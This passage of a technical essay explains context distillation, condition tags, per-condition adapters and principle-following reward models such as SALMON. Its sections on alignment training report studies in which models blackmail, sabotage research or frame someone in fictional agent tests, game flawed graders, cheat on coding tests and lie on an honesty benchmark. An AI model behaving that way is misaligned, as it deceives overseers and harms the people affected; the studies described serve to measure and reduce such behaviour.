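The weights depend on the prompt, and this can hide the problem during testing. Researchers may ask about "electrolyte degradation" where customers ask about "battery wear". If 95% of the training questions containing "electrolyte" came from the research assistant, the student will answer nearly all such questions at length. On held-out questions from each product, it may seem to have learned both conditions when it has learned to guess the product from the vocabulary. A customer who uses the technical word will then get the long answer. The company can detect this by asking the same questions in both products and comparing the answers.

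### Keeping a short tag

The simplest repair is to change the fifth step. Instead of deleting the system prompt, the company replaces it with a short condition tag $t(c)$, such as "Product: support" or "Product: research", and keeps the tag in the student's input both in training and in use. The objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid c,x)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid t(c),x)\big)\Big].$$

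Each weight in the mixture is now the probability of a condition given both the prompt and the tag. If every condition has its own tag, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the mixture contains a single teacher and the loss can again reach zero. The tag is only a few words long and replaces a prompt that may be thousands of words long.

The company should also train on some untagged examples that show a default behaviour, because otherwise the student's behaviour is unspecified when an application omits the tag. For medical dosing questions, the sensible default is the strictest rule. The tag has to be in a part of the input that users cannot write to, or they could switch products by typing it.

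Tags do not help with a condition that the company adds later, because a student trained on 200 tags has learned no meaning for a 201st. A descriptive tag such as "Style: brief" may still work, because the model learned the word before distillation, but the tag is then a very short prompt, and the student will fill in its meaning as a judge fills in a vague principle. Tags are more promising for combinations of conditions. With ten two-way settings, the tag could have one field per setting, so the company would not have to invent 1,024 separate tags. It would still have to test whether the student handles combinations that never appeared in training.

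### A separate adapter for each condition

The condition can also determine which weights the company loads. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains and adds to a frozen model. With one adapter per condition, the company loads the support adapter for the bot and the research adapter for the assistant, and neither affects the other. The company can add a condition by training a new adapter, without changing the existing 200.

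*Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared separate adapters with a single adapter that receives one context after another. The contexts were documents rather than behavioural prompts, and the model was tested on questions about them. On 300 documents from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right answer 13.5% of the time without the document and 78.2% of the time with the document in its context. With the right separate adapter instead of the document, it scored 43.3%. Three methods that wrote the documents successively into one adapter all scored below 1%, worse than the model without the documents.

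Part of the reason is that the model forgets earlier contexts as it is trained on new ones. Zheng and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, a model distilled on several contexts in turn behaves as though all of them were in its prompt. Distilling the brief prompt and then the thorough one would therefore resemble giving the model both instructions at once, so the company should start each adapter from the original model.

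When the system had to find the right adapter itself, accuracy fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. A company that knows which product a conversation belongs to avoids this loss, but not the larger drop from 78.2% to 43.3% caused by distillation. That drop may be much smaller for behaviour, because a brevity prompt contains one instruction while a passage contains many facts, but these experiments did not test that.

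An adapter can also make a model less accurate on prompts it was not meant for. On general-knowledge questions unrelated to the documents, the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 47.8% alone and 37.3% with a retrieved adapter always switched on. Zheng and colleagues added a gate that switches the adapter off when the model is unsure of its first word, which brought accuracy back to 45.6%. The gate relies on the model being more confident when its adapter contains the answer. That might not hold for an adapter for dosing rules, because a model can be confident about a dose with or without the rules. The company would then need another way to recognise dosing questions.

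*Doc-to-LoRA* removes the separate training run for each adapter. Charakorn and colleagues train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, on a large collection of contexts. Training minimises the same forward KL, averaged over contexts as well as queries. The trained hypernetwork then produces an adapter for an unseen context in one pass. This took less than a second per SQuAD passage for Gemma 2 2B, while ordinary distillation took more than 100 seconds because it had to generate questions first. The adapted model reached 82.5% of its performance with the passage in context.

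At 100 seconds each, 200 adapters would take about five and a half hours, so a company with a fixed list of conditions gains little from the extra speed. Speed matters more when conditions change daily or differ between users. It is also uncertain whether the method works for instructions. In the closest test, Charakorn and colleagues gave the hypernetwork the question and the model only the passage, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Word-level recall fell from 0.740 to 0.587, but precision fell much further, from 0.720 to 0.044. The model sometimes gave the right answer along with a lot of other text, which a brevity condition should prevent. The hypernetwork had trained only on documents, and one trained on system prompts might do better.

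### Training on the student's own answers

Ordinary context distillation trains the student only on text that the teacher wrote. In use, the student continues its own text, including any mistakes. Suppose the distilled bot opens its answer with a digression on battery chemistry. The teacher, prompted to be brief, never did this, so the student has no training examples of getting back to the point.

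Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write the answer instead. The teacher reads the system prompt, the question and the student's answer so far, and at each position gives its own probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n}\right], \qquad d_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\big\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid c,h_t)\big).$$

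Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the student's answer, and $h_t$ is the question together with the part of the answer before position $t$. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over questions and the student's answers to them. If the student has answered the laptop question in two sentences, the brief teacher puts a high probability on stopping there, and the student learns to stop.

The student's distribution now comes first in the divergence, which makes this the reverse KL. The forward KL penalises a student for missing any answer the teacher might produce, so a small student that cannot match them all tends to spread its probability too widely. Under the reverse KL, the penalty is for answers the teacher would not produce, so the student concentrates on the teacher's most likely answers.

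Ye and colleagues tested the method on two system prompts that earlier work had optimised, one for multiple-choice medical questions and one for safety classification, which included spotting hate speech. Each student had a frozen teacher of the same size, and the test sets had 500 questions each. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Distilled on teacher's answers | Distilled on own answers |
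|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

Training on the student's own answers did better in five of the six rows, by 1.1 to 5.3 points. With 500 questions, the standard error of each figure is about 2 points, so the smaller gaps could be chance, though their consistency is some evidence of a real effect. The comparison also changes both the source of the answers and the direction of the KL, so it does not show which of them helps.

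Every distilled student also outscored the prompted model it was copying, which suggests that it learned more than the prompt contained. Ye and colleagues attribute the same result in similar experiments on maths and games to the student's training on questions that the prompted model was never given, and this probably applies here too. The scores therefore show that distillation can improve performance on a task, but they are a poor measure of how faithfully the student follows the prompt. With a condition like brevity, for example, answers shorter than the teacher's would be a mistake.

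The method's clearer advantage is that it preserves the model's other abilities. Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt from Qwen2.5 7B into the 3B model and then tested the student on medical questions, which the training had not covered. The student trained on its own answers kept roughly its original accuracy, about 4 points above the one trained on the teacher's answers. After training on a navigation game, the gap on a test of instruction following was about 2 points. Even a few points matter, because a company that distils a brevity prompt into its bot still wants the bot to know the company's products.

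The teacher should stay frozen during this training. When Ye and colleagues used one model as both teacher and student and updated the two together, Qwen2.5 3B reached 50.0% medical accuracy, compared with 56.8% with a frozen teacher, and some runs eventually diverged.

Training on the student's own answers does not remove the need for tags. If the company deletes the brief and thorough prompts and minimises the weighted reverse KL over whole answers, the best student is

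$$q(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_c p_c(y\mid x)^{w_c},$$

a geometric average of the teachers, scaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This average is high only for answers that both teachers find acceptable. With the probabilities from the laptop example, the one-paragraph answer rises from 19% under the forward KL to 52%, and the other two get 24% each. The student has moved towards a compromise that neither product asked for. It will look more consistent than the student trained with the forward KL, so the failure may be harder to notice.

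### Good behaviour with and without reasons

The method for copying the teacher's answers matters less if those answers are poor examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared several sets of answers while trying to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional tests where the model, acting as an agent, could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

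The researchers first generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios without an extra system prompt and used a judge to keep only those in which the model resisted the temptation. Training on these reduced the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%. They then generated answers with an extra system prompt that told the model to reflect on its role, act openly, keep to established rules and leave final decisions to people. They filtered these transcripts in the same way and removed the extra prompt before training. Training on the transcripts generated with the best such prompt reduced the rate to about 3%.

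Every transcript in both sets showed the model behaving well, but the prompted answers more often explained the ethical reasons for the choice, while the others might ignore the temptation. The result was similar when Kutasov and colleagues cut some of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the gain did not come from more data. This result supports the case for distilling prompted answers rather than only filtering unprompted ones.

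The system prompt was not always enough. Kutasov and colleagues also built a smaller dataset in which users ask for advice on their own ethical dilemmas. A model drafted each answer under a system prompt that encouraged agreement with Anthropic's constitution, then reread the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it. Training on the rewritten answers reduced the misbehaviour rate to about 1%. With the system prompt but no rewriting, the rate was 19%. A company could similarly have the teacher revise each answer against the principle before filtering.

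The advice data was also much less like the test than the first set of scenarios, and it produced a model that did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios that closely resembled the test had lowered the test score without improving held-out measures of misalignment. The choice of prompts in the second step therefore affects how widely the behaviour generalises, and a model that does well on questions similar to its training prompts may not do well on others.

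### Training gpt-oss-20b on a constitution

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, combined context distillation with two other stages to train gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Their constitution had five rules: never game an evaluation, be honest, avoid harm, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The original model lacked the last two preferences, which made it easy to tell whether the trained model had learned them.

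Khursheed and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents that described the rules in various settings. Kutasov and colleagues had found that such documents taught the contents of a constitution better than the same material rewritten as questions and answers. The second stage was context distillation. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote questions to which a rule applied, and gpt-oss-20b answered them with the constitution in its prompt and an instruction to consider it while reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues kept the examples in which both the reasoning and the answer agreed with the constitution, removed the constitution and the instruction from the prompts, and mixed in maths and coding problems. The third stage was 60 steps of reinforcement learning, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the judge and rewarded answers that followed the constitution.

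The trained models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. They also gave harmful answers to fewer requests disguised as maths problems than the original model, which did so 8% of the time. The original model already gave no harmful answers to undisguised harmful requests, so training could not improve that result. The trained models gamed fewer single-turn tasks whose prompts reveal a flawed grading method, such as a thank-you note that earns points for each word like "grateful".

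That last improvement did not extend to programming. The trained models cheated about as often as the original on coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating, because the tests contradict the instructions. Two of the three versions of the model did somewhat worse than the original in the tests of blackmail and similar behaviour, and the third did about the same. Lying on the MASK honesty benchmark fell after the first two stages, then returned close to its original rate after reinforcement learning. Scores for scientific knowledge and instruction following dropped after the document stage and largely recovered by the end.

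The MASK result suggests that the judge's reward partly undid the effects of the documents and distillation, though each version of the model had only one training run. Overall, the results match the training data fairly closely, since the distillation stage used questions about the rules and the models improved most when asked a question. Later reinforcement learning that rewarded rule-breaking overrode much of this training, but the improvements that Kutasov and colleagues measured survived later training that rewarded harmlessness.

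Khursheed and colleagues trained three versions of a model, each with a different constitution, to find out whether giving reasons for rules helps. The first constitution stated only the rules, the second said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. For example, its reason for avoiding harm was that other countries would not adopt American AI they could not trust. When asked about their preferences, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited American interests, so both had learned the reasons, but the models' behaviour differed little.

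*Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li and colleagues (2026), had a more favourable result for giving reasons. According to Khursheed and colleagues, it found that models were less likely to reinterpret a rule in order to break it when the rules came with the values behind them than when the same rules were given alone. Kutasov and colleagues also favour giving reasons, but they varied the reasoning in the training answers, while Khursheed and colleagues varied it in the constitution. The results are compatible if a reason helps mainly when the teacher uses it in its answers. Loyalty to America is also a roundabout reason for honesty or avoiding harm, and a more natural one might have worked better.

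The customer-service bot can't explain in its answer why it is being brief without making the answer too long. If the model reasons before it answers, the company can let the teacher discuss the principle in its reasoning and keep the visible answer short, as Khursheed and colleagues did with their constitution.

### Errors that distillation passes on

If the prompted teacher leaves out a needed safety warning in 10% of its answers, an ideal student will too, and more training examples bring a real student closer to that rate. A stronger teacher can help. Ye and colleagues found that notes written by an 8-billion-parameter model could lower the maths scores of smaller models when placed directly in their prompts, but the smaller models improved when the larger model read the notes and acted as their teacher. Similarly, a company whose small model follows a long system prompt badly can give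 the prompt to a larger model and train the small one to imitate it.

Filtering removes some lapses. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 answers lack the warning, and the judge catches 80% of these but wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. Then 20 bad and 855 good answers remain, so the failure rate falls from 10% to 2.3%. Running the same judge again will not remove the remaining failures, because it cannot detect them.

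A biased judge can make the data worse than the teacher's own output. If $a(x,y)$ is the probability that the judge accepts an answer, the student's target after filtering is

$$\pi_F(y\mid c,x) = \frac{a(x,y)\,\pi_T(y\mid c,x)}{\sum_{y'} a(x,y')\,\pi_T(y'\mid c,x)}.$$

Suppose 80% of the teacher's answers include the warning, but the judge misclassifies it as padding and accepts only 45% of those answers, against 90% of the shorter ones. The share with the warning falls to 67% among the accepted answers, so the student learns the judge's mistake even though the teacher wrote the text. Kutasov and colleagues encountered a similarly weak filter when they selected transcripts by the score of Anthropic's preference model, which reduced misbehaviour even less than their judge did. They believe the preference model was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in those scenarios.

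Filtering also removes the hardest questions. If the teacher nearly always fails on drug interactions, few of those examples remain, and the student gets little practice on a topic where it needs a lot. The company should count rejections by topic and write or revise answers for the topics that lose most of their examples. When the student trains on its own answers, there are no teacher answers to discard, so the student learns from the teacher's unfiltered probabilities. The company can still drop whole questions, but on the rest, a teacher that tends to omit warnings will teach the student to omit them.

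Changing a principle means repeating most of the work. If the company decides that the bot should always offer a link to the full instructions, it has to edit the system prompt, generate and filter new answers, and train again. The training can be short. Ye and colleagues used 50 steps of 128 examples, or 6,400 student answers per system prompt. The company should start from the model as it was before distillation, since training the old student further may leave traces of the old rule. It can also try the new wording as an ordinary system prompt for a few weeks and distil it only once the wording has stopped changing.

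## Training a reward model on comparisons made under principles

A company that rewords a principle can keep using an instructable reward model, but it would have to retrain a distilled bot on new answers. The reward model must first learn how a principle should affect a score, using comparisons in which the stated principle determines which response is better. SALMON gets these comparisons from a language model judge.

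### Scoring two responses under one principle

Sun and colleagues started with the model that SELF-ALIGN had produced from Llama 2 70B. They sampled two responses from it to each of about 9,800 opening prompts from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers. The same model then judged each pair, using a prompt that contained the two responses, labelled A and B, and a single principle. The researchers calculated the difference between the log probabilities that the model gave to "A" and "B" as its next token, rather than asking for a written verdict. This difference indicates both which response the judge prefers and how strongly.

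Language models often favour an option because of its position, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged. Let $p_k(\mathrm{A}\mid y_0,y_1)$ be the probability of answering "A" under principle $k$ when $y_0$ is listed as A and $y_1$ as B. The score for $y_0$ over $y_1$ is

$$s_k = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{p_k(\mathrm{A}\mid y_0,y_1)}{p_k(\mathrm{B}\mid y_0,y_1)} + \log\frac{p_k(\mathrm{B}\mid y_1,y_0)}{p_k(\mathrm{A}\mid y_1,y_0)}\right].$$

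Suppose the principle is Concise, and $y_0$ is the two-sentence answer to the laptop question. With that answer listed as A, the judge might give "A" 90% and "B" 10%, a log-probability difference of 2.20. With the order reversed, it might give the short answer 45% and the long one 55%, a difference of −0.20. The two orders produce different winners. Averaging them gives 1.00 in favour of the short answer, because the swap cancels a constant bias of 1.20 towards whichever response is listed as A. The swap would not cancel a general preference for long responses, because that preference favours the same answer in both orders.

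The judge used ten principles: Concise, Honest and Accurate, Ethical, Natural and Fluent, Specific, Educational and Engaging, Methodical, Multilingual, Creative, and Comprehensive. The 14 principles that SALMON includes in its total of 31 are the ones for reinforcement learning. Scoring 9,800 pairs under ten principles in two orders takes about 196,000 passes through the judge, but each pass only computes the probabilities for one token.

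### From ten scores to one label

During reinforcement learning the reward model has to read several principles at once, so Sun and colleagues trained it on lists. For each prompt they drew a random subset of the ten principles and replaced some of them with negative versions. Negating a principle reverses its score. The principle with the largest difference, in either direction, then sets the label for the whole list. If $z_k$ is 1 for an ordinary principle and −1 for a negated one, and $S$ is the list, the rule is

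$$k^{*} = \arg\max_{k\in S}|s_k|, \qquad \text{label} = \begin{cases} y_0 & \text{if } z_{k^{*}}\,s_{k^{*}} > 0,\\ y_1 & \text{if } z_{k^{*}}\,s_{k^{*}} < 0.\end{cases}$$

The reward model has the architecture of Llama 2 with one extra linear layer, which turns the representation of the last token into a number. Its input contains the response, the user's prompt and the list of principles. Training uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as RLHF, and the loss takes into account only which response the judge scored higher, not by how much. A pair whose scores differ by 0.1 therefore counts as much as one whose scores differ by 5, although the smaller difference is more likely to be noise.

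Negating some principles helps force the reward model to use the list. If a principle were negated half the time, every list that favours one response would have an opposite list that favours the other, so a model that ignored the principles would be right only half the time. Pitis and colleagues paired opposing criteria for the same reason. Drawing three of ten principles and either keeping or negating each one gives 960 possible lists for a single pair of responses. Sun and colleagues also found that negation helped the reward model interpret prohibitions, which they later used to discourage habits such as self-praise.

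However, the label comes from reversing the original score, and the judge doesn't compare the responses again under the negative wording. This is reasonable for Ethical, where the less ethical response should win under the negated principle. It works badly for Concise, because the negative version describes evasion. Neither laptop answer is evasive, but the reversed score makes the six-paragraph answer the winner under that wording. A company that wants negative principles should have the judge compare the responses under them, which removes the mismatch but doubles the number of judge calls.

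### When one principle outvotes the others

Sun and colleagues illustrate the label with three principles, one of them negated. Their example gives each response its own score, but only the differences matter:

| Principle | Response A | Response B | A minus B | After negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ethical, negated | 3 | 5 | −2 | +2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | +1 | +1 |

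Ethical has the largest difference, and negating it turns B's 2-point advantage into a 2-point advantage for A. The reward model therefore learns to score A higher under this list. All three principles favour A once Ethical is negated, so a majority vote or the sum of the last column would also choose A.

When the principles conflict, the rule can choose a different response from the one favoured by the sum of the differences and by most of the principles. If A still leads by 2 points under negated Ethical, but B leads by 1.5 under both Concise and Specific, the label is still A because 2 is the largest difference. However, the sum is now $2-1.5-1.5=-1$, which favours B, as do two of the three principles.

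The reward model's input nevertheless ends its list of principles with "A good response should meet all of the above criteria." In the altered example, A is worse than B on two of the three principles and still gets the higher score. The sentence is the same in every example, so the model can learn its meaning only from the labels, which follow the strongest principle. Training therefore gives "all" a different meaning, and a developer can't later rely on the word to protect a safety principle.

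How often this happens depends on how often the principles disagree. If three principles had independent, normally distributed differences with the same spread, the one with the largest difference would disagree with both others in 25% of comparisons. In about 9% of all comparisons, the other two would together outweigh it, so the label would contradict the sum. Real principles are not independent, and some produce larger differences than others, so the true rate could be well above or below 9%.

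Choosing the label by the principle with the largest difference can be more accurate than adding the differences when only one principle is relevant. Suppose that principle favours A by 2, and nine irrelevant ones each contribute a random difference with a standard deviation of 0.5. Adding all ten gives the wrong label about 9% of the time, while using only the largest almost never does. This advantage disappears when several principles are relevant, as safety and brevity are in the reply about a swollen battery.

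The company could instead keep only the pairs in which one response is at least as good on every listed principle. The labels would then match the word "all". Under the same assumption of three independent principles, this would discard three-quarters of the examples, which is affordable when a model's label costs less than a cent. But the remaining examples would contain no conflicts between principles, so the reward model would not learn how to resolve them. To teach that, the company needs conflicting pairs labelled according to its stated order of priority, with the order written into the input.

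### Human preferences inside the reward model

SALMON's count of zero preference labels for Dromedary-2 excludes labels from existing datasets. Before training the reward model on synthetic comparisons, Sun and colleagues trained it on 160,000 human preferences from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP).

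The pairs in the Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) dataset have been called synthetic, perhaps because a rule derives each label. Stanford describes them as collective human preferences. Each pair is two Reddit comments replying to the same question. If the later comment has the higher score, the dataset records it as preferred, because an earlier comment could have collected more votes just by being visible for longer. Nobody asked the voters to compare the two comments, and seeing a high score may have encouraged more votes, but the information in the label still comes from people.

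The reward model therefore learned from 320,000 human preferences, about 33 for every pair of synthetic responses. Sun and colleagues included them to improve generalisation and prevent reward hacking, following Meta, which had also combined public preference data with its own. The figure of zero is fair as a count of new annotation, but it is misleading about where the reward model's judgement came from.

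They also tested the reward models on held-out comparisons from HH-RLHF. The table below gives the percentage of pairs where each model agreed with the human label. The judge rows give results for the SELF-ALIGN model when it was asked directly which response was more helpful or more harmless.

| Model | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model after human preferences only | 71.8 | 70.3 |
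| Final reward model, helpful principles | 72.1 | 64.1 |
| Final reward model, safety principles | 59.2 | 71.2 |
| Judge, asked for the more helpful | 68.4 | 44.2 |
| Judge, asked for the more harmless | 67.2 | 54.3 |
| Llama 2 helpfulness reward model | 72.0 | 71.0 |
| Llama 2 safety reward model | 55.4 | 74.7 |

With the right principles, the final reward model roughly matches Meta's helpfulness model on both sets. But the synthetic comparisons and principles raised its accuracy by only 0.3 points on helpful pairs and 0.9 on harmless ones. Even with 2,000 pairs in each set, the standard error of each accuracy figure would be about one point, so neither gain is clear evidence of an improvement.

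The reward model's accuracy on harmlessness very probably came from the human labels. The judge chose the more harmless response only 54.3% of the time, so its labels would have carried little information about harm. A model can become more accurate than a noisy judge by averaging over many labels, but the reward model had already reached 70.3% before it was trained on any of the judge's labels. The comparison with SteamSHP-XL, which Stanford trained on SHP and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, also supports this. In Sun and colleagues' test, SteamSHP-XL agreed with the human label on 66.8% of helpful pairs but only 34.2% of harmless ones. It is a much smaller model, but a result so far below 50% suggests that it often chose the response that complied with a harmful request. Training on helpfulness data evidently does not make a model accurate on harmlessness, and Stanford itself advises against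 using SHP to reduce harm.

The source of the helpfulness accuracy is less certain. The judge reached 68.4% on helpfulness, so a reward model trained only on its labels might have come close to 72%. Sun and colleagues did not report such a model, so it is unclear whether the human preferences were necessary to reach this accuracy. The tests also favour the human data, because the held-out pairs come from the same collection as half of the 320,000 training pairs.

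The principles made one clear difference. Replacing the helpful principles with safety principles, without changing the model's weights, lowered accuracy on helpful pairs by 12.9 points and raised it on harmless pairs by 7.1. Plausibly, the model learned to recognise helpful and harmless responses from the human preferences, and learned from the synthetic comparisons which of those qualities to favour under a given list of principles.

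This is still useful to a company with 200 conditions, which could train once on the same 320,000 public preferences and write principles for each condition instead of collecting a million condition-specific labels. But the public preferences cover general helpfulness and harm. If a condition depends on something else, such as whether an answer includes the right warning for a particular drug, the reward model can learn it only from the judge's labels. A company in 2026 would have far stronger models to choose from, so the judge's 54.3% should not be taken as a forecast, but it is a reason to measure the judge on each kind of condition before training on its labels.

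### Why the researchers added bonuses for length and language

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their judge sometimes struggled to tell which response was more helpful, and that this lowered the quality of the synthetic labels. They had wanted to start from a base model without borrowing an assistant that someone else had already aligned, so a stronger judge was not an option. They compensated by adding two rewards that do not depend on a model's judgement. If $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, the reward for training the policy, before the KL penalty, is

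$$R(x,y,S) = r_\theta(x,y,S) + \lambda(x)\,\frac{|y|}{1024} + b(x,y).$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ is 5 for general questions and −2 for reasoning questions, and the maximum length is 1,024 tokens. The last term, $b$, is a bonus given when an automatic tool detects that the response is in the same language as the prompt.

The length bonus reflects the researchers' observation that users and well-trained assistants tend to favour longer responses, which often examine an issue more fully. For reasoning questions, the bonus becomes a penalty.

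A coefficient of 5 is large. Suppose the two-sentence laptop answer has 50 tokens and the six-paragraph answer has 600. The long answer receives an extra $5\times 550/1024\approx 2.7$ points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the reward model would have to prefer the short answer with a probability of about 94% to cancel this bonus. The customer-service bot could therefore learn to write long answers even with a well-trained reward model and a clear brevity principle.

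The bonus therefore acts like a principle in favour of long answers, but it applies whichever principles are drawn. The 14 principles for reinforcement learning also favour long answers, since they include Comprehensive but not Concise, which the judge used for labelling. These choices suit the kind of general assistant that SALMON was meant to produce. A company that wants short answers would have to drop the bonus or make its coefficient depend on the condition, as Sun and colleagues did for reasoning questions.

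They added the language bonus after noticing that weak assistants occasionally answered non-English prompts in English. Both the labelling list and the reinforcement learning list already contained a Multilingual principle requiring the assistant to use the user's language. The principle may have failed because the judge applied it poorly. The random draws also left it out of most rewards. The bonus applies to every response, and software can check a response's language more reliably than a weak judge can. The company can likewise use code to check other conditions with a mechanical test, such as a word limit or a required link, and leave the reward model to judge whether the answer contains what the customer needs.

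### Dromedary-2 compared with Llama 2 chat

Sun and colleagues then used the reward model and bonuses to train the SELF-ALIGN model by reinforcement learning, and called the result Dromedary-2. They reused the prompts from the distillation stage and added 7,500 maths problems. The table compares the model before and after this training with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Dromedary-2 | Llama 2 chat |
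|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, overall | 6.91 | 7.37 | 6.88 |
| MT-Bench, opening questions | 7.48 | 7.77 | 7.04 |
| MT-Bench, follow-ups | 6.34 | 6.96 | 6.73 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate (%) | not reported | 88.32 | 92.66 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative (%) | 75 | 84 | 64 |

Reinforcement learning produced almost all of Dromedary-2's lead on MT-Bench. It helped most on follow-up questions, where the distilled model had trailed, even though the main prompt set again contained only the first query of each conversation.

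AlpacaEval gives the opposite ranking. It measures how often a model's answer beats one from Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, across 805 prompts. The model trained on more than a million human comparisons scored 4.34 points higher than the one trained with principles. That gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, and the researchers left human evaluation to future work. They had rewarded length during training and had noted that well-aligned assistants tend to prefer longer responses. If GPT-4 shares that preference, part of the MT-Bench gain may come from the length bonus. In one published sample, the user asks what superposition is in quantum physics and how it relates to entanglement. Before reinforcement learning, the model answers in two short paragraphs. Afterwards, it writes an introduction, four numbered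 sections and a summary, and one section covers applications the user had not asked about. The researchers chose this sample by hand, so it doesn't show how common this change is.

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model rated whether answers were truthful and informative. Reinforcement learning raised Dromedary-2's share of truthful answers from 89% to 98%, and the share that were both truthful and informative from 75% to 84%. The share that were truthful but uninformative stayed at 14%, so the gain does not seem to come from dodging more questions. Dromedary-2's 20-point lead over Llama 2 chat on the combined measure is approximate, because Llama 2 chat's 64% comes from Meta's own report, which may have used a different GPT-3 judge. A high score on TruthfulQA does not mean that a model is generally accurate, and Sun and colleagues observed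 that Dromedary-2 sometimes invented information and made reasoning errors.

The comparison with Llama 2 chat also does not isolate the effect of replacing human labels. The two models differed in their prompts, fine-tuning data and rewards, and both reward models had learned from public human preferences. The comparison does show that one team could train an assistant that was competitive by 2023 standards without collecting any preference labels of its own.

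### Later datasets for principle-following reward models

Yu and colleagues' RewardAnything replaced the pairs with ranked lists of responses. Each training example contains a principle, a prompt and a ranked list, and the reward model writes out its reasoning before it scores and ranks the responses. Training rewards evaluations that match the correct ranking, so the model can learn from several responses at once. Four commercial and open models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, supplied the labels. These are much stronger judges than SALMON's, but their developers had already trained them with human feedback. The company doesn't have to collect labels if it uses these models, though the judgements still depend on people.

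*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a method from NVIDIA, derives its principles from human feedback. It starts with a public dataset of 40,821 prompts, each with two responses. Up to three annotators had written a paragraph of feedback on each response. A language model turned this feedback into principles with yes-or-no answers. For example, if a reviewer praises corrected code but complains about missing comments, the model might record "yes" for following the user's requirements and "no" for inline comments.

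A reward model trained on this data takes one response and one principle and predicts whether the response satisfies the principle. This avoids two of SALMON's problems. Other principles in the list cannot outweigh the one being judged, and a "no" label comes from a reviewer's complaint instead of a reversed score. But a yes-or-no answer does not distinguish a slightly wordy reply from a very wordy one.

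Wang and colleagues required the language model to quote the feedback that supported each principle, because without this requirement it often invented principles. They also dropped the 13.8% of principles that a response had only partly satisfied. They then kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same response had raised a similar one, as measured by a model that compares the meanings of short texts. This last step reduced about 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or roughly 33,000 if matching ones are counted once. Three volunteers then checked 126 of the extracted principles, and their majority view agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases.

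The agreement filter removes one person's odd opinions, but it also removes points that only one person had the expertise to notice. If only one annotator notices that an answer omits a drug interaction, the filter discards that point. For a medical dosing condition, the company would do better to have a specialist check such points than to require three people to agree.

The principles in the remaining data are also mostly very short. Wang and colleagues had 1,414 distinct principles, of which 55% are a single word, such as "clarity", and fewer than 0.1% have more than five words. The company's brevity principle has four sentences and an order of priority, so a reward model trained on this data would have to apply a principle unlike almost any it had seen in training.

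## Testing reward models on principles they were not trained on

An instructable reward model saves money only if it can apply principles that were absent from its training data. If the company adds a 201st condition and has to collect 5,000 comparisons before the model applies it correctly, it spends as much as before and also has to write the principle. If the model applies the new principle without more training, the company only has to write a few sentences and run a small set of checks. Sun and colleagues' tests of SALMON do not show whether its reward model can do this, because they used new prompts under familiar kinds of principle. Other researchers could not easily find out, because the SALMON reward model and its synthetic comparisons were not public. Yu and colleagues point to this gap, and in June 2025 they published RewardAnything and RABench, a benchmark made from principles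 kept out of RewardAnything's training.

### How RewardAnything learns from four judges

Yu and colleagues sorted their 200 principles into content, structure, tone, logic and style, then used 150 for training and kept 50 for RABench. One content principle is to include detail and relevant examples, and one style principle is to use concise language without jargon, so the set includes conditions much like those of the research assistant and the customer-service bot.

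RABench contains responses from ten language models, each given a prompt and a principle to follow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the responses, scoring each from 1 to 5 and ranking them all. An algorithm then combined the four sets of judgments into a reference ranking. It searches the judges' rankings for the longest sequence, skipping responses where necessary, in which enough judges (three of the four, for example) score every response at least as high as the next one. That sequence forms the top of the reference ranking, and the skipped responses go below it in the order given by the judge whose ranking supplied the sequence.

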